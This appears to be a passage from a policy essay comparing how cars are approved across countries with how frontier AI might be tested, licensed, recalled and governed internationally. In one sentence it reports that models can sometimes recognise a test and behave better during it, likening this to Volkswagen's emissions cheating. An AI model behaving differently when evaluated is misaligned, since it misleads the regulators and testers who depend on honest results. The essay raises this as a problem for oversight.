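Unlike a car under type approval, an AI model doesn't need a rule that permits it, so most of the world is in the position Nevada was in before 2011. Approval before sale may also come too late for AI, because a model used only by its developer might help to build a more dangerous successor or break into other companies' computers, whereas a prototype car locked in a factory can't hurt anyone outside it. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before internal use as well.

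The quality of any approval depends on who does the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement would be only as strong as CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would need the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggests the US government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The Dutch authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing Tesla's driver assistance over 18 months. Fitting 3,000 hours into a 30-day review would take about 18 people working full time. Any rich country could afford to hire them, but knowing what to test is a harder problem.

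A carmaker needs mutual recognition because each country can otherwise keep its cars out, whereas an AI developer can offer a model online in a hundred countries without their approval. Those countries have to accept the home government's judgement, much as Japan has to accept a German approval, but without first agreeing on a common rule. They can still block a service, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI restored it about a month later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Blocking gives a country some leverage over a company that wants its customers, but determined users can get round it, and it doesn't protect the country from an attacker using the same model elsewhere.

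AI developers want foreign customers, which gives importing countries some influence if they can agree on what to ask for. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, raises concerns about American restrictions partly because Chinese competitors could gain sales abroad.

Countries competing to host frontier AI have little to ask for yet, because there is no agreed test that a model must pass. Transformer complained that the American government withdrew Anthropic's models without formal tests or published thresholds. Governments could adapt the safety case from UN Regulation No. 185. This might help rivals agree on a text, as it did for cars, but it would also make leniency just as hard for outsiders to detect. Testing models also poses a problem that testing brakes doesn't, because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen similarly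 programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less until it was over.

The protection AI most clearly lacks is that harm falls where a government gave permission. When Arizona let Uber test with little scrutiny, the person who died was in Arizona, and the state's governor had to answer for it. But an AI model released in one country can help a criminal in a second country attack a hospital in a third. In the payoff example, governments chose leniency once half of the harm fell abroad. If a model's harm were spread evenly over the world's population, Britain would suffer less than 1% of the harm from a model it had permitted.

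A very large harm may hurt the host country enough to make it care. Mythos alarmed the American government partly because American networks were exposed to it. So national self-interest may offer decent protection against a catastrophe everybody can see coming, but little against a steady stream of smaller attacks on foreigners.

A developer can recall an AI model within minutes by switching it off on its own computers, while a carmaker may take months to reach every owner of a recalled car. But Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. They cannot recall copies on other people's machines, so any checking that matters has to happen before such a model is released.

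The legal power to order a withdrawal is also uncertain, even in the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export control law is a strained basis for what happened to Anthropic. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the president couldn't lawfully create mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department had explicit power to suspend Cruise and used it within weeks.

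### Certifying countries instead of products

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to supply several of the missing protections at once. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and certify countries, rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would need to have adequate rules and enforce them.

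Certified countries would enforce the certificate through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that frontier AI requires. Developers who moved to a country for its lax rules would then be unable to get chips there or sell their products to certified countries. In the payoff example, leniency would then no longer attract firms.

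Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea partly from aviation, where it has some history. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico had improved its oversight enough to regain its rating. The American regulator checked Mexico's aviation regulator, so it didn't need to inspect every Mexican aircraft itself.

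The car agreements have no equally strong check on approval authorities. Certifying whole countries would address that weakness, because a country could lose its certificate if its authority accepted poor safety cases.

Enforcing the import ban would be much harder than grounding an airline. An inspector can see which airline operates a plane, but can't easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. For the same reason, the "California effect" seems to work better for a product's properties than for how it was made. Controls on chips look more practical, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

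It would also be hard to get the most important countries to join. The United States and China accepted the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles only under the weaker of the two UN treaties. Accepting a certificate that could make them lose their chips or their customers would be a far bigger commitment. If they stayed out, the certified countries would have to ban goods made with most of the world's best models, and would probably drop the ban before the United States and China agreed to join.

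### The pull of European rules

Importing countries might have some influence without a new organisation. In their 2022 report *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Anu Bradford's account of the EU's global influence to AI. They described two ways European rules could spread. Companies may follow them everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe, or other governments may copy them into law. They expected both to happen with parts of the AI Act, and thought large American companies with high-risk systems were particularly likely to apply European rules outside Europe.

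That prediction is weaker for now, because Europe has postponed those duties under the AI Act. A company has no reason to redesign its hiring software worldwide to satisfy a rule that doesn't apply yet.

Tesla made its driver assistance system safer when it needed the votes of France, Germany and other EU countries. So a large market can get real safety improvements from an American company if the company still needs its approval to sell there. But the Dutch authority says that the European and American versions of the software differ, so there is no reason to assume that the improvements spread to Texas.

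Frontier AI probably works in a similar way. Training a model costs so much that a developer will rarely train a second one for Europe, so European requirements about training should have effects elsewhere. But filters, age checks and warnings are cheap to vary by country. A developer can also launch later in Europe, as several have done with particular features. European rules give a developer little reason to change a model it never offers in Europe, so the EU's influence is likely to be weakest over models that developers keep for their own use.

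### Whether giving up safety rules wins a race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri accepts that countries are competing over AI but denies that dropping safety rules helps them win. Abiri argues that the strategy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and racing ahead makes a country more secure.

Abiri thinks deregulating AI does not give a country a lasting lead, speed up innovation or make the country more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that sacrifices safety for speed gets a few months' advantage. Well-designed rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. A race without safeguards spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons to everyone, and encourages each side to deploy systems that nobody can control. If every country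 deregulates because it expects the others to, all of them end up less safe.

Those who favour lighter rules answer that delay also does harm, because people go without better medicine or safer transport, and a country that holds back its developers may lose the market to a rival. RANE makes the second argument about the American restrictions of June 2026. OpenAI went along with the government's request but said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. The James Madison Institute worries instead that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as control over what a model may say.

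The car record supports Abiri on being first to pass laws, but less clearly on leading in technology. Germany's early laws brought it no lasting advantage at either Level 3 or Level 4. Waymo's early start in Phoenix did give it a lasting advantage, and the company has since driven far more miles without a driver than its American competitors. Running a service for years gave it experience that rivals couldn't copy. AI models are easier to copy than taxi fleets, so Abiri may still be right about them, but the 9% and 2% come from a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Two models that seem almost equal in ordinary conversation can differ a good deal at finding security flaws.

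The evidence on whether rules slow developers down is mixed. The duties attached to Level 3 may have helped push Mercedes and BMW back to driver assistance, which counts against the claim that the benefits of good rules usually outweigh the burdens. But California's permits didn't drive self-driving companies away, and companies in Pennsylvania chose to join a voluntary scheme. Something similar may be happening in AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) relays a report that some in the industry now miss Biden-style regulation after June's sudden changes. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* attributes the uncertainty to case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

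The AI delays so far have been short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the government's consent to a broad one. German drivers waited four and a half years for a car that qualified under their 2017 law. Even a full 30-day review is unlikely to decide who leads in AI, though a month matters more in AI than in car manufacturing. Unpredictability may do more damage than delay. A foreign company that loses access to an American model overnight has good reason to look for another supplier. It would have much less reason to if access depended on a published test with a deadline.

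The argument against delay is strongest where AI replaces something dangerous. Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, so keeping them off the road would have led to more injuries. An AI system that diagnoses illness better than an overworked doctor would be a similar case. A model that can design a pathogen does not replace an equally dangerous human activity. It would make sense for countries to approve the first kind of system quickly and the second slowly, but a frontier model may have both capabilities, and its developer wants to release them together.

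Self-driving cars provide almost no evidence about Abiri's third point, because a Chinese lead in driverless taxis wouldn't threaten American security the way a lead in hacking might. The events of 2026 are better evidence. The US government was committed to beating China, but when an American company built a model that was very good at hacking, the government decided, at least for a few weeks, that it was safer to restrict the company. This shows that the pressure to deregulate has limits even in Washington, though it doesn't settle whether the decision was wise.

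### The time it took

The UN took eleven years, from 2015 to 2026, to produce rules for driverless vehicles. Even raising the speed limit in Regulation No. 157 took 21 months. If a similar programme for frontier AI began with Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and took as long, it would finish in 2038.

Governments could take their time with cars because, in most of the countries that apply UN Regulations, a driverless car not covered by a rule stayed off the market or ran only as a trial. Carmakers complained about the wait, but few people were exposed to untested systems in the meantime. With AI, companies keep releasing models while diplomats negotiate. National laws are quicker but may still be too slow. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem to be the 18 months before most of its measures would apply, though the government would almost immediately get emergency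 powers to halt a model.

Some of the UN's work was useful before it was finished. Britain, for example, based the assessment for its driverless pilots on the draft of Regulation No. 185. Governments could likewise use the AI Security Institute's proposed standards to decide what to ask of developers, without waiting for twenty countries to sign them.

Britain plans to agree on international principles before passing its own AI law. Germany and Japan did the opposite with self-driving cars. Both legislated first, then helped to write the common rule and were willing to let it replace their own. Neither seems to have lost influence in Geneva by having a law at home, and their officials had practical experience to bring to the negotiations. A temporary British law could give Britain's officials similar experience to bring to the Manchester Compact.

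It wouldn't secure the two most important signatures, those of the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. Both supported the UN's rules for driverless vehicles, but those rules left each free to decide what to put into its own law.
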